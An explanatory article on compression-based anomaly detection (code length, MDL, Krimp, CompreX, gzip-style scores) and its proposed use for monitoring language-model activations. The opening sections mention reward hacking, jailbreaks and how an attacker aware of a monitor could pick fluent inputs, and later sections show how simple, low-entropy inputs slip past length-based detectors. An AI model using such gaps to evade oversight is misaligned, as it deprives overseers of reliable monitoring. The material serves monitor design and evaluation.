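# Detecting unusual internal states of AI models by how poorly they compress

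## Code length as a measure of how unusual something is

Compression-based anomaly detection scores how unusual an item is by counting the bits a compressor needs to describe it. An analyst fits the compressor to mostly normal data and freezes it. The compressor needs more bits for new items that lack the regularities of the normal data than for items that share them, and the detector flags any item whose code is longer than a chosen threshold. Smets and Vreeken, in *The Odd One Out*, developed this method for binary records and tested it on screening newborn babies for rare diseases, where healthy examples are plentiful and sick ones are scarce.

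The proposal for AI systems is to apply the same procedure to neural network activations, by fitting a compressor to those that a deployed network computes on ordinary inputs and flagging any later activation that takes too many bits to encode. The compressor needs only normal data, so nobody has to specify in advance what trouble looks like. Most safety monitors for language models are instead classifiers that learn from labelled unsafe examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that such labels rarely keep up with new kinds of harm and new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). The main difficulty with the compression approach is that it is unclear whether the flagged activations indicate anything an operator cares about.

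### Activations, and why anyone would watch them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Monitoring work often uses the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model that *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) focuses on, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, which makes about 100,000 numbers per token and 100 million for a conversation of a thousand tokens.

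Detectors keep a fraction of this. Chen and colleagues took one layer at the last token of the model's response, so each response became a single vector (of 4,096 numbers, for some of their models). *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses every token at several layers to spot reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) while the model is still responding. The choice of layers and tokens limits what a detector can find, because a strange state halfway through a response, for example, may leave no trace at the last token.

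Text is easier to collect and interpret than activations, so using activations needs justification. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), which concerns access to internal states in running models, argues that prompts and final outputs alone no longer capture the risk signals. One reason to believe this is that a network can produce the same sentence through different internal computations, which can't be distinguished from the sentence alone. Activations are also available before the model answers, and the monitor in *Confidence Without Cause* uses them at that point. Activations may still add nothing in a given case, so that paper compares its probe, a classifier that takes activations as input, with eight predictors that use no internal states.

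### Three different targets

"Unusual" can describe an input, an attack, or the model's processing of an input. Discussions of monitoring often fail to distinguish these, although a detector that works for one may be useless for another.

Unfamiliar inputs are the best-studied target. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) frames the problem as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Such examples are called out-of-distribution (OOD). For a deployed monitor, the relevant comparison is with the data used to define normal, which may be much narrower than the model's training data. For example, a chemistry question is OOD for a monitor fitted to legal queries, but it is usually harmless.

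Crafted inputs are different because someone chose them to make the model fail. They include jailbreaks and images with tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer. Some look bizarre, such as a request followed by gibberish. Others are fluent and unremarkable, and an attacker who knows about the monitor has good reason to prefer those.

A network may also process a familiar-looking input with an unusual computation. *Confidence Without Cause* studies physics questions where a model's answer may depend on a superficial cue. These questions look ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar text would not flag them. Any detectable difference would be in the activations.

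Chen and colleagues set a threshold at which one of their detectors flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, then ran it on two harmless datasets that were not part of its normal data. It flagged between 12% and 92% of the examples in them, depending on the language model. The detector therefore recognized unfamiliar inputs fairly well on some of these models, but it would raise many false alarms if used to detect danger.

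### From probability to bits

A code replaces each item with a string of binary digits, and an efficient code gives the short strings to the common items. For an ideal code the relation is exact. If item x has probability p(x), its code length is

L(x) = −log₂ p(x).

An item with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, an item with probability 1/4 takes two, and each further halving of the probability adds one more. Probabilities of independent items multiply, so their code lengths add.

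If a source emits 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5, an ideal code uses log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits, for each 0 and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for each 1. The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits per symbol, so a typical run of 10,000 symbols shrinks to roughly 7,200 bits. Fractions of a bit can't be transmitted, but rounding adds at most one bit in total when the whole sequence is coded together. Blier and Ollivier (2018) also point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the code length of a set of labels is exactly the cross-entropy loss that training a classifier minimises. So any model that outputs probabilities can serve as the compressor, and the code length can be calculated without writing a compressed file.

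The logarithm comes from a limit on how many short strings there are to hand out. Codewords have to remain separable once they stand next to each other. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, gives the example of writing dice totals in plain binary: the string 1110110110 could mean 3, 2, 1, 2, 6 or equally 1, 6, 1, 5, 2. A prefix-free code avoids this by never using one codeword as the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality gives the condition for such a code to exist:

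Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, with the sum running over all items x.

Every prefix-free code satisfies the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, where L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x. Conversely, any set of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix-free code. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 reach the limit exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Because their sum is at most 1, the terms 2^(−L(x)) behave like probabilities, and setting each one equal to p(x) gives L(x) = −log₂ p(x).

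The inequality means that no code can give everything a short codeword. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any given code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. This holds only if the code is chosen before the data is seen, because afterwards anyone can design a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword 1. For the same reason, a detector has to freeze its normal code, the one fitted to normal data.

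### The excess, and what hides it

Suppose the normal code is ideal for a distribution p, but new items come from another distribution q. Their average code length is

Σ q(x) × (−log₂ p(x)) = H(q) + D(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, the average code length under the best possible code for q. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)), the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from q with a code optimized for p. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Compression-based detectors rely on this excess.

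If the new data in the two-symbol example are fair coin tosses, the code built for the 4/5 source uses an average of (0.32 + 2.32)/2, or about 1.32 bits per symbol, while a code for fair tosses would use 1. The excess of about 0.32 bits per symbol adds up to about 320 bits over a thousand symbols, which is easy to detect.

However, a detector that adds up bits measures only the sum of the excess and the entropy H(q), and H(q) can fall enough to hide the excess. Suppose the new data is all zeros. The excess is again 0.32 bits per symbol, but the entropy is now zero, so the total is 0.32 bits, well below the 0.72 for normal data. A run of a thousand zeros is extremely improbable for this source, yet a detector that looks for long codes would rank it as more normal than the normal data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) used this decomposition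 to explain why image models often assign higher likelihood, and so shorter codes, to simple images from a dataset they weren't trained on.

Real normal codes are also imperfect. Write p̂ for the fitted distribution. The gap between the average lengths of new and normal data is then

D(q‖p̂) − D(p‖p̂) + H(q) − H(p),

which is the form that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from. Even a very good fit, with D(p‖p̂) near zero, leaves the difference in entropies untouched. One remedy is to encode each item a second time with an alternative code that has no tie to the normal data, and to score the difference between the two lengths. H(q) appears in both averages and cancels, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show. What remains depends on how well the alternative code suits the new data, so the choice of that code matters a good deal.

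All of these are statements about averages. A single item gives one noisy reading, and long sequences are easier to judge than short ones.

### Choosing the compressor

So far we have taken the distribution p as given, but in practice somebody has to fit it to normal data. Choosing the distribution that encodes this data in the fewest bits leads to overfitting. Grünwald illustrates this with Markov chains, models in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones. With no limit on that number, some chain always gives the observed sequence probability 1 and encodes it in zero bits. That chain has memorised its data, and it would flag everything new as unusual if used as the code for normal data.

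The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Galbrun traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, charges for the model as well. Among the candidate models M for data D, choose the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Memorising no longer pays, because the memorised data reappear in L(M). Smets and Vreeken's detector chooses its dictionary of patterns in this way.

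The main difficulty is L(M), the code length of the model, because it depends on how the model is encoded. Sending a neural network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, about 200 times what it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with no model at all. Blier and Ollivier avoid sending the parameters. Their sender encodes a first block of labels with a default model, trains on that block, uses the trained model to encode the next block, and repeats this until all the labels are sent, while the receiver carries out the same training. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 then take about 45,000 bits instead of 166,000, so a large network can compress data well even when the bits needed to convey the model are counted. The anomaly score can leave out L(M), because once the analyst has frozen the normal code, L(M) is the same for every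 item and cannot change their ranking.

MDL is based on an ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, that no algorithm can compute for every string. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A thousand repetitions of "baobab" have a very short program, whereas the same letters in random order need a program that contains them all. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant, but that constant can exceed the differences in K between short strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the bound K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a constant, for any computable distribution P. The bound holds because one way to describe x is to describe P first and then use its code. A practical code length that includes the description of the model is therefore an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant.

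Even if K were computable, it would not be enough for a monitor, because it measures how complex a string is in itself, not how far the string departs from the normal data. The run of zeros has a tiny K but is still an obvious anomaly.

### Measuring a detector

The detector flags an item when its score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it, called the AUROC, equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

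AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* cautions that it is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. Many papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which can differ widely between detectors with similar AUROCs. One baseline in Chen and colleagues is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped densities fitted to activations from safe examples. Its score is a likelihood, which is closely related to code length, although a code length for real-valued vectors also requires a choice of precision. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.906 on the language model Llama 3 8B and 0.925 on GPT-oss-20B, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 38% of the unsafe cases on Llama and 73% on GPT-oss. A high AUROC also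 does not establish what a monitor has detected, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that even a value of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

FPR95 is the measure most likely to mislead, because papers disagree about which class is "positive". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal items that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal items as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it correctly passes 95% of normal items. This equals one minus the true-positive rate at 5% false positives when anomalies are the positive class. The Gaussian mixture on Llama has an FPR95 of 62% under the second convention,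 but its FPR95 under the first can't be calculated from that figure. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch conventions without saying so. Papers still differ, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also treats normal items as positive.

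The compression literature also uses "false positive" inconsistently. Smets and Vreeken call the normal class positive, so a normal record that their detector flags is a "false negative", but a figure caption in the same paper labels that error rate "false positive". From here on, a false positive is a normal item that a detector flags, whatever the cited paper calls it. FPR95 is the share of normal items flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

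## Detectors that learn a dictionary of normal patterns

Smets and Vreeken's detector, OC3 (one-class classification by compression), works on records that are sets of items, such as the products in a shopping basket. Its normal code is a dictionary of patterns, which are sets of items that often occur together. Tables with attributes like colour or blood type also fit this format, because each attribute-value pair, such as "colour = red", can be an item. Activations are lists of real numbers, so they have to be converted first. Dictionary detectors are still a good place to start, because anyone can read the dictionary and check by hand why a record received its score.

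### Building the dictionary

OC3 gets its dictionary from an algorithm called Krimp. *KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2011) describes the algorithm in full. The dictionary lists patterns and gives each one a codeword. It always includes each individual item as a pattern, so that any record can be encoded. To encode a record, Krimp goes through the patterns from largest to smallest and picks the first one whose items are all in the record. It sets those items aside and repeats the process on the rest. The patterns it picks, which never overlap, are called the record's cover.

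The usage of a pattern is the number of records whose cover includes it. Patterns with high usage get short codewords:

L(X) = −log₂(usage(X) / total usage),

where the total usage is the sum over all patterns in the dictionary. The code length of a record is the sum of the lengths L(X) for the patterns in its cover.

The harder problem is choosing which patterns to include. Krimp's candidates are all sets of items that occur together in at least some minimum number of records. It starts with a dictionary of single items and tests the candidates one at a time, from most to least frequent, taking larger sets first when frequencies are tied. For each candidate, it re-encodes the whole database and computes the MDL total. It keeps the candidate if the total falls and otherwise discards it permanently.

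Vreeken and colleagues illustrate this with a database of eight records, recast here as shopping baskets. Five baskets hold bread, butter and jam, one holds bread and butter, one holds only bread and one only butter. With single items alone, the dictionary and the data together take 39.4 bits. The first candidate, {bread, butter}, occurs in six baskets. Adding it lowers the total to 38.6 bits, so Krimp keeps it. The next candidate, {bread, butter, jam}, lowers the total to 32.6 bits. {bread, butter} now covers only one basket, so it may add more bits to the dictionary than it saves in the data. An optional pruning step checks for this by removing patterns whose usage has dropped. Removing {bread, butter} lowers the total to 25.8 bits, so the final dictionary holds only {bread, butter, jam} and the individual items.

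Krimp doesn't guarantee the best dictionary, because an exhaustive search is infeasible. With only six different items, there are already about 5 × 10^87 combinations of dictionary and reading order to try on one record. Shortcuts are also hard to find, since a new pattern can take items away from patterns that were working well, and the only way to learn its net effect is to re-encode the data. Lowering the minimum frequency for candidates gives a better dictionary but a much longer list to test. *Slim* (Smets and Vreeken) avoids this list by building patterns directly from the data, which gives better compression and works on large, dense databases. *GRIMP* (Nawaz, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) applies a genetic algorithm to the search.

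### Scoring a new record

OC3 runs Krimp on normal records and then freezes the dictionary. Suppose the frozen dictionary, for some other database, is this one:

| Pattern | Usage | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 60 | 0.74 |
| {d} | 20 | 2.32 |
| {a} | 10 | 3.32 |
| {b} | 6 | 4.06 |
| {c} | 4 | 4.64 |

The record {a, b, c, d} takes two codewords, of 0.74 and 2.32 bits, for a total of about 3.1 bits. The record {a, b, d} has one fewer item but takes about 9.7 bits, because without c the large pattern no longer fits, and a and b each need their own long codeword. Item a occurs in 70 normal records and b in 66, so neither is rare, but seeing them without c is unusual. A detector that looked at each item separately would have trouble noticing this.

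Krimp encodes only the items that are present, so short records get short codes even when they are unusual. In the same example, a record that contains only d takes 2.3 bits, less than {a, b, c, d}, even if no normal record has ever lacked a, b and c together. This is a case of the problem with low-entropy data, where unusual inputs pass as normal if they are simple enough. The problem can't arise in quite this form in tables where every record has a value for every attribute, because all records then have the same number of items.

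Items that never appear alone in the training data cause the opposite problem. In the basket example, jam always comes with bread and butter, so {jam} has a usage of zero, and the formula gives a basket with only jam an infinite code length. A detector needs finite scores to rank such records. The usual fix is to add a small count to every possibility. *Categorical anomaly detection in heterogeneous data using minimum description length clustering* (Cheney and Berrada, 2020) does this for its simple codes.

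Other detectors use frequent patterns without compression. FPOutlier, for example, gives each record a score that grows with the number of frequent patterns in it, and treats low scores as anomalous. Berrada, Cheney and colleagues (2019), in *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance*, point out that a record with many common patterns can then score as normal even if it contains a strange item. Code length is less prone to this problem, because the strange item still adds bits to the total, however few bits the rest of the record needs.

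### How well OC3 separates classes

Smets and Vreeken tested OC3 on 13 public classification datasets, treating each class in turn as normal and all the others as anomalies. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which scores each tenth of the data with a model fitted to the rest. They compared OC3 with two standard one-class detectors. Support vector data description (SVDD) draws a boundary around the normal data, and the nearest-neighbour method scores a record by its distance to the closest normal records. OC3's average AUROC was 0.846, close to the 0.847 of SVDD, which Smets and Vreeken had tuned for high accuracy, and above the 0.801 of nearest neighbours.

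The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Records | OC3 | SVDD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pen Digits | 10,992 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chess (king and rook against king) | 28,056 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Connect-4 | 67,557 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Breast | 699 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Chess (k-k) | 3,196 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
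| Pageblocks | 5,473 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Pima | 768 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

OC3 tends to do best on large datasets, as one would expect, since it has to learn which combinations are common. It does poorly on the second chess dataset, where Smets and Vreeken had to set the minimum frequency at 400 records to keep the candidate list manageable. They suspect that this left some characteristic patterns out of the dictionary.

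On Pima and Pageblocks, OC3 is close to guessing. Smets and Vreeken explain that both datasets contain many records that are identical except for their class label. A detector has to give identical records the same score, so it can't avoid errors on them. This surely explains part of the result, but SVDD reached 0.65 on the same Pima records, so they contain some usable signal. The standard deviation of OC3's scores on Pima is 0.29, which is too large to be just noise between rounds of cross-validation. Most likely OC3 scores well above 0.5 when one of the two classes counts as normal and well below 0.5 when the other does. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the anomalies tended to take fewer bits than the normal records, which can happen when the anomalous class is more uniform.

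OC3 explicitly assumes that normal and anomalous records come from well-separated distributions, which Smets and Vreeken call unavoidable for a detector trained only on normal data. A better compressor won't help if the distributions are not well separated. When the assumption holds, a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data do little harm, because the dictionary will still fit the majority better.

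An operator with a few known anomalies can check the assumption in advance. The operator makes many variants of each anomaly by swapping items, preferring swaps that keep the code short, and then encodes the variants with the normal dictionary. If their code lengths overlap heavily with those of normal records, the detector is unlikely to work. On Pen Digits, 10,000 variants of four anomalies gave a close, slightly pessimistic estimate of the real anomalies' code lengths. But the check relies on future anomalies resembling the known ones, which is a strong assumption for a detector meant to catch anomalies nobody has seen.

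### Explaining a flag

The cover of a flagged record explains its score. A normal record is usually covered by one or more large patterns and perhaps a few single items, all with short codewords, while an anomaly is covered mostly by single items with long codewords. An analyst can also list by hand the common patterns missing from the record, since Krimp dictionaries typically have no more than a few hundred patterns.

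A further check is to find how few changes would make the record normal. Smets and Vreeken give an algorithm that covers the record again with the largest patterns it can find, but allows a set number of missing items. In the example above, adding c to {a, b, d} shortens its encoding from 9.7 bits to 3.1, so the missing c accounts for nearly the whole score. Such a record may well be a data-entry error. In their newborn screening data, Smets and Vreeken altered one item of a normal record, and the algorithm recovered the original exactly. For a real anomaly in the same data, changing one item barely shortened the encoding.

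Smets and Vreeken describe SVDD and nearest neighbours as black boxes by comparison. This is a little harsh on nearest neighbours, which can at least return the normal records closest to the flagged one, but neither method scores each part of a record. A bit count is the exact sum of contributions from the patterns in the cover, so an analyst can use those contributions to see where to look, though not to judge whether the anomaly matters.

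### Several dictionaries instead of one

A single dictionary is wasteful when attributes fall into unrelated groups. Suppose every record contains one of two equally common patterns over its first few attributes and, independently, one of two equally common patterns over the rest. In a single dictionary, each of the four patterns accounts for a quarter of the total usage and gets a 2-bit codeword, so every record takes 4 bits. With a separate dictionary for each group, each pattern takes 1 bit and each record takes 2. A single dictionary could also reach 2 bits per record by storing all four combinations, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added group.

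CompreX, which Akoglu, Tong and colleagues (2012), in *Fast and reliable anomaly detection in categorical data*, introduced, learns both the groups and their dictionaries. Akoglu (2012), in *Mining and Modeling Real-world Networks*, gives the details. CompreX starts with one small dictionary per attribute. For each pair of groups F and G it computes the information gain,

IG(F, G) = H(F) + H(G) − H(F, G),

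which is the average number of bits per record that encoding the two groups together could save. The gain is zero for independent groups. CompreX then tries to merge pairs, starting with those that have the highest gain per attribute, and adds the joint patterns to the merged dictionary in order of frequency. The gain alone would favour merging everything, since it is never negative. MDL prevents this, because a merged dictionary takes more bits to describe and CompreX accepts a merger only if the overall total falls. The procedure needs no list of candidates and no minimum frequency. A record's anomaly score is the sum of its code lengths under all the dictionaries.

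Akoglu compared CompreX with Krimp on 17 detection tasks, each with a few records from one class hidden among many from another. She fitted both compressors to the mixed data, without a clean set of normal records. Mean average precision (the share of flagged records that are true anomalies, averaged over all detection rates) was 0.48 for CompreX and 0.26 for Krimp. The gap was large on some tasks, such as car evaluations (0.99 against 0.06), and absent on others. Both did well on Mushroom (1.00 and 0.93), where poisonous specimens have quite different features from edible ones. Both failed on Connect-4 (0.02 and 0.01), where the task is to predict the winner from an early board position.

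Four further datasets are more relevant to activations, because their attributes are numbers. Akoglu divided each attribute's range into intervals and treated the intervals as categories. CompreX reached a mean average precision of 0.59, compared with 0.23 for Krimp and 0.45 for the local outlier factor, a standard method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. These figures use the best intervals for CompreX and the best neighbour count for the local outlier factor, which an operator couldn't choose without labelled anomalies. On one dataset, the choice of intervals affected Krimp much more than CompreX. Across five ways of dividing the same numbers into intervals, Krimp's average precision ranged from 0.02 to 0.40, while CompreX's stayed between 0.87 and 1.00.

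Akoglu also ran CompreX on the email network of the energy company Enron, with 14 features for each address, such as the number of connections among its contacts. The average address took 6.7 bits to encode, and the top five took more than 100 bits each. The chief operating officer's address took the most, and its contacts had the most connections among them. That is unusual, but roughly what one would expect of a chief operating officer.

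Code length can also be used to detect anomalies in graphs and numerical data. Noble and Cook (2003), in *Graph-Based Anomaly Detection*, repeatedly find the substructure that best compresses a graph and replace it with a single node, then treat the parts that compress poorly as anomalous. Böhm and colleagues (2009), in *CoCo*, score points in numerical data by how many bits it takes to encode them relative to their neighbours. Graphs pose an added difficulty because their objects have long-range correlations, as Akoglu, Tong and Koutra note in *Graph based Anomaly Detection and Description*, and an object may be unusual only in relation to distant ones.

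### When normal data comes from several sources

Normal data often comes from several sources with quite different patterns. On a computer, for example, system processes and user programs behave differently, and both are normal. Cheney and Berrada argue that a single code can fail on such data, because a record may be close to the overall average without resembling data from any of the sources.

For example, suppose half of all processes come from a source that performs action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, and the other half come from a source with these figures reversed. Each action then occurs in half of the processes. A code that treats the two actions as independent uses 1 bit for each, so every process takes exactly 2 bits, including one that performs both A and B. A mixture has one code per source, and uses 1 bit to identify the source before encoding the actions with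 that source's code. A typical process now takes about 1.03 bits, while a process that performs both actions needs about 7.7 bits, whichever source is chosen.

In general, the score of a record x under a mixture is

L(x) = min over i of [L(i) + L(x|Mᵢ)],

where L(i) is the cost of naming source i and Mᵢ is the code for that source. Nobody has to label the sources. The fitting procedure of Cheney and Berrada is a variant of k-means clustering, with code length in place of distance. It assigns the records to k groups at random, fits a code to each group, moves every record to the group whose code describes it in the fewest bits, and repeats these steps until the total stops falling. It does this for increasing values of k and keeps the value with the smallest MDL total.

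Cheney and Berrada tried this on artificial data with three large sources and three anomalies drawn from the average of the sources. A single code ranked the anomalies 35th, 1,315th and 1,655th. The mixture ranked them 17th, 42nd and 109th and compressed the data by a further 30% or more.

That data was designed to favour a mixture, so the tests on 14 real datasets say more. Eight of these come from a security exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each record in them describes one process on a computer under simulated attack, and on most of the machines fewer than one process in a thousand belonged to the attack. The other six are general datasets. The simplest code in the comparison treats all attributes as independent. Averaging the AUROCs that Cheney and Berrada report gives:

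| | One simple code | Mixture of simple codes | Krimp | CompreX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight security datasets | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Six general datasets | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The mixture helps on the security data, where the sources differ, and makes no difference on average elsewhere. It makes a very simple code competitive with elaborate dictionaries. When Cheney and Berrada fitted mixtures of Krimp or CompreX codes, the gains were smaller, and for Krimp a single group was often the best choice. They suggest that the dictionaries already adapt to mixed data, which makes sense because one dictionary can hold the characteristic patterns of several sources.

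CompreX's large advantage over Krimp in Akoglu's tests shrinks here. The two are level on the security data, and most of the gap on the general datasets comes from the king-and-rook chess endgames, where Krimp's AUROC is only 0.32. Krimp reached 0.95 on records from the same endgames in the OC3 benchmark, where it learned each class separately. Here it learned from all the classes at once, with one very rare class as the anomaly. The choice of what to count as normal can evidently matter more than the choice of compressor. This concern also applies to activations. A general-purpose language model handles code, poetry and arithmetic, so a detector may need separate codes for local clusters of activations.

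Simple methods also did well in earlier work on data from the same security exercise. Berrada and colleagues compared OC3, CompreX and two other pattern-based detectors with a method that only averages how common each of a record's attribute values is. The simple method did as well as the others or better, and it typically ranked at least part of the attack in the top 1% of processes, sometimes the top 0.1%. This seems to conflict with Cheney and Berrada's finding that one simple code generally does worse than the dictionaries. However, the two simple methods differ, since one adds probabilities and the other adds their logarithms, and Berrada and colleagues also used more kinds of attributes, including program names and network addresses. At the least, anyone who proposes an elaborate compressor should compare it with plain frequencies.

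Better compression did not always mean better detection. On Probe, one of the general datasets, the mixture compressed the data more than a single simple code did, but the AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.937. Cheney and Berrada suspect that the anomalies lie close to one of the large groups. The anomalies may instead have formed their own group. They make up 6.4% of the records, or about 4,000, which can be enough to justify a separate code, and that code would make them look normal. An operator can guard against this by fitting the mixture only to vetted data, but vetting makes the method less convenient, since it otherwise needs no labels.

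## General-purpose compressors, and anomalies that compress well

Krimp and CompreX build a new compressor for each dataset. An analyst can instead use an existing one, such as gzip, a common file-compression tool. The analyst compresses a file of normal data, appends the item being tested, compresses the longer file, and takes the increase in compressed size as the anomaly score. Since gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, an item that resembles the normal data adds little to the compressed size.

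Wang, Han and Fang (2011) demonstrate this on strings of digits in *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*. Their normal data are 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235, which gzip turns into 30 bytes. This is more than the 16 original characters because gzip adds a fixed header, but the header cancels out when the compressed size before appending a string is subtracted from the size after. Appending 1234 adds nothing to the compressed size, 1237 adds one byte and 32145 adds five.

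### From gzip to grammars

Wang and colleagues use gzip only for this illustration and advise against running it on real logs. Gzip searches for repeats only within a window of recent data, so most of a long training log has no effect on the score. It also works on bytes, whereas the natural unit of a log is a whole entry. And it reads the file as one continuous string, so in the example it can exploit "34123", a pattern that exists only because two sequences happen to be adjacent.

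Their own detector compresses sequences with a grammar, which gives each repeated phrase a symbol and a rule that defines it. Rules can refer to one another. For the sequences 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1237, the grammar has one rule for 123, one for each of the three distinct sequences, and a top rule that lists those three. Together the rules contain 12 symbols. Adding 1239 takes two more symbols (the one for 123, then a 9), while adding 2238 takes four. The anomaly score is either the number of symbols added or that number divided by the length of the sequence.

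Wang and colleagues tried this on a bug in the web server lighttpd that makes a few requests time out. Their training log recorded every line of code that the server executed during 500 correct requests. The grammar reduced the log's 3.3 million entries to 2,793 symbols. They then ran 1,000 new requests. The two that timed out added 41 symbols each, and no other request added more than 3. In the caching system memcached, three faulty requests out of 1,003 added 27 symbols each, and no other request added more than one. Wang and colleagues argue that the memcached bug would be hard to detect from the probability of moving from one log entry to the next, because each step was valid.

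Their tests on attacked programs were less clear-cut. For the screen-locking program xlock, they trained on the system calls (requests to the operating system) of 61 normal runs, then scored ten normal runs and two attacks. The highest total came from a normal run of about 21,000 entries, which added 776 symbols, compared with 183 and 176 for the attacks. Per entry, the attacks scored 0.37 and 0.38, and no normal run exceeded 0.11. Dividing by length was therefore needed to distinguish the attacks from normal runs, but it would dilute the score of a brief anomaly in a long sequence. The method was also slow. Training on 9.2 million system calls from another program took more than four hours, and scoring ran at 89 entries per second.

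*Time series anomaly discovery with grammar-based compression* applies the same principle to numerical series. Its method treats stretches that a grammar fails to compress as anomalies, and can find several of different lengths at once.

### Dissimilarity and frozen dictionaries

Keogh, Lonardi and Ratanamahatana proposed a related score in 2004, the compression-based dissimilarity measure (CDM):

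CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y)),

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two sequences joined together. The value is close to 1 when the sequences have nothing in common and lower when they share patterns. To detect anomalies, let x be the normal data and y the item. The appeal of this score is that there is almost nothing to set. Keogh, Lonardi and colleagues (2007), in *Compression-based data mining of sequential data*, warn that methods with many parameters can miss real patterns when someone sets them badly, or report patterns that don't exist.

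CDM compares the compressed size of y alone with the amount y adds to the compressed size when it is appended to the normal data x. The saving, 1 − CDM, equals C(y) minus that added amount, all divided by C(x) + C(y). A compressor that adapts quickly rarely does much worse on y after reading x than it would from a fresh start, so CDM can hardly rise above 1. The score can therefore show that the normal data did not help encode y, but not that y contradicts them.

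A frozen code doesn't have this ceiling. In *A Pattern Dictionary Method for Anomaly Detection*, Sabeti, Oh and colleagues (2022) store every string that occurs in the normal data, up to a maximum length, and give frequent strings shorter codewords than rarer ones of the same length. To encode a new sequence, the detector splits it into phrases, each the longest dictionary match that starts where the previous phrase ended. Each phrase takes the bits in its codeword, plus log₂ of the maximum length in bits to specify its length.

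One of their examples builds a dictionary from the training string ABACADABBACCADDABABACADAB, with entries of up to three letters. The new string ABACAD splits into ABA and CAD. Each takes a 3-bit codeword plus 1.58 bits to encode its length, for a total of about 9.2 bits. The string CBDBCD also has six letters, all found in the training string, but none of its adjacent pairs occurs there, so it splits into single letters and takes about 25.5 bits.

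Sabeti and colleagues tested the method on the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic time series. They trained on 3,000 normal points and hid 500 points from a version of the equation with two constants doubled in the middle of 1,000 normal ones. A window of 100 points slid along the result. Because the dictionary needs discrete symbols, they rounded the values to 90, 45 or 10 levels. The table gives the average AUROC over 200 such tests:

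| Method | 90 levels | 45 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern dictionary | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.930 |
| Pattern dictionary minus a general compressor | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| Ziv–Merhav (number of phrases copied from normal data) | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| CDM | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| Distance to nearest normal window | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Frequency of short substrings | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.725 |

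At the finest resolution, the four compression methods are practically tied, because scores vary by about 0.01 between tests. At ten levels, CDM does much worse than the others, although it was meant to need no tuning. The Ziv–Merhav method only counts phrases, yet it matches or beats the dictionary's carefully chosen codewords. Subtracting the length under a general compressor gives the best result at every resolution, but the gain is at most 0.018.

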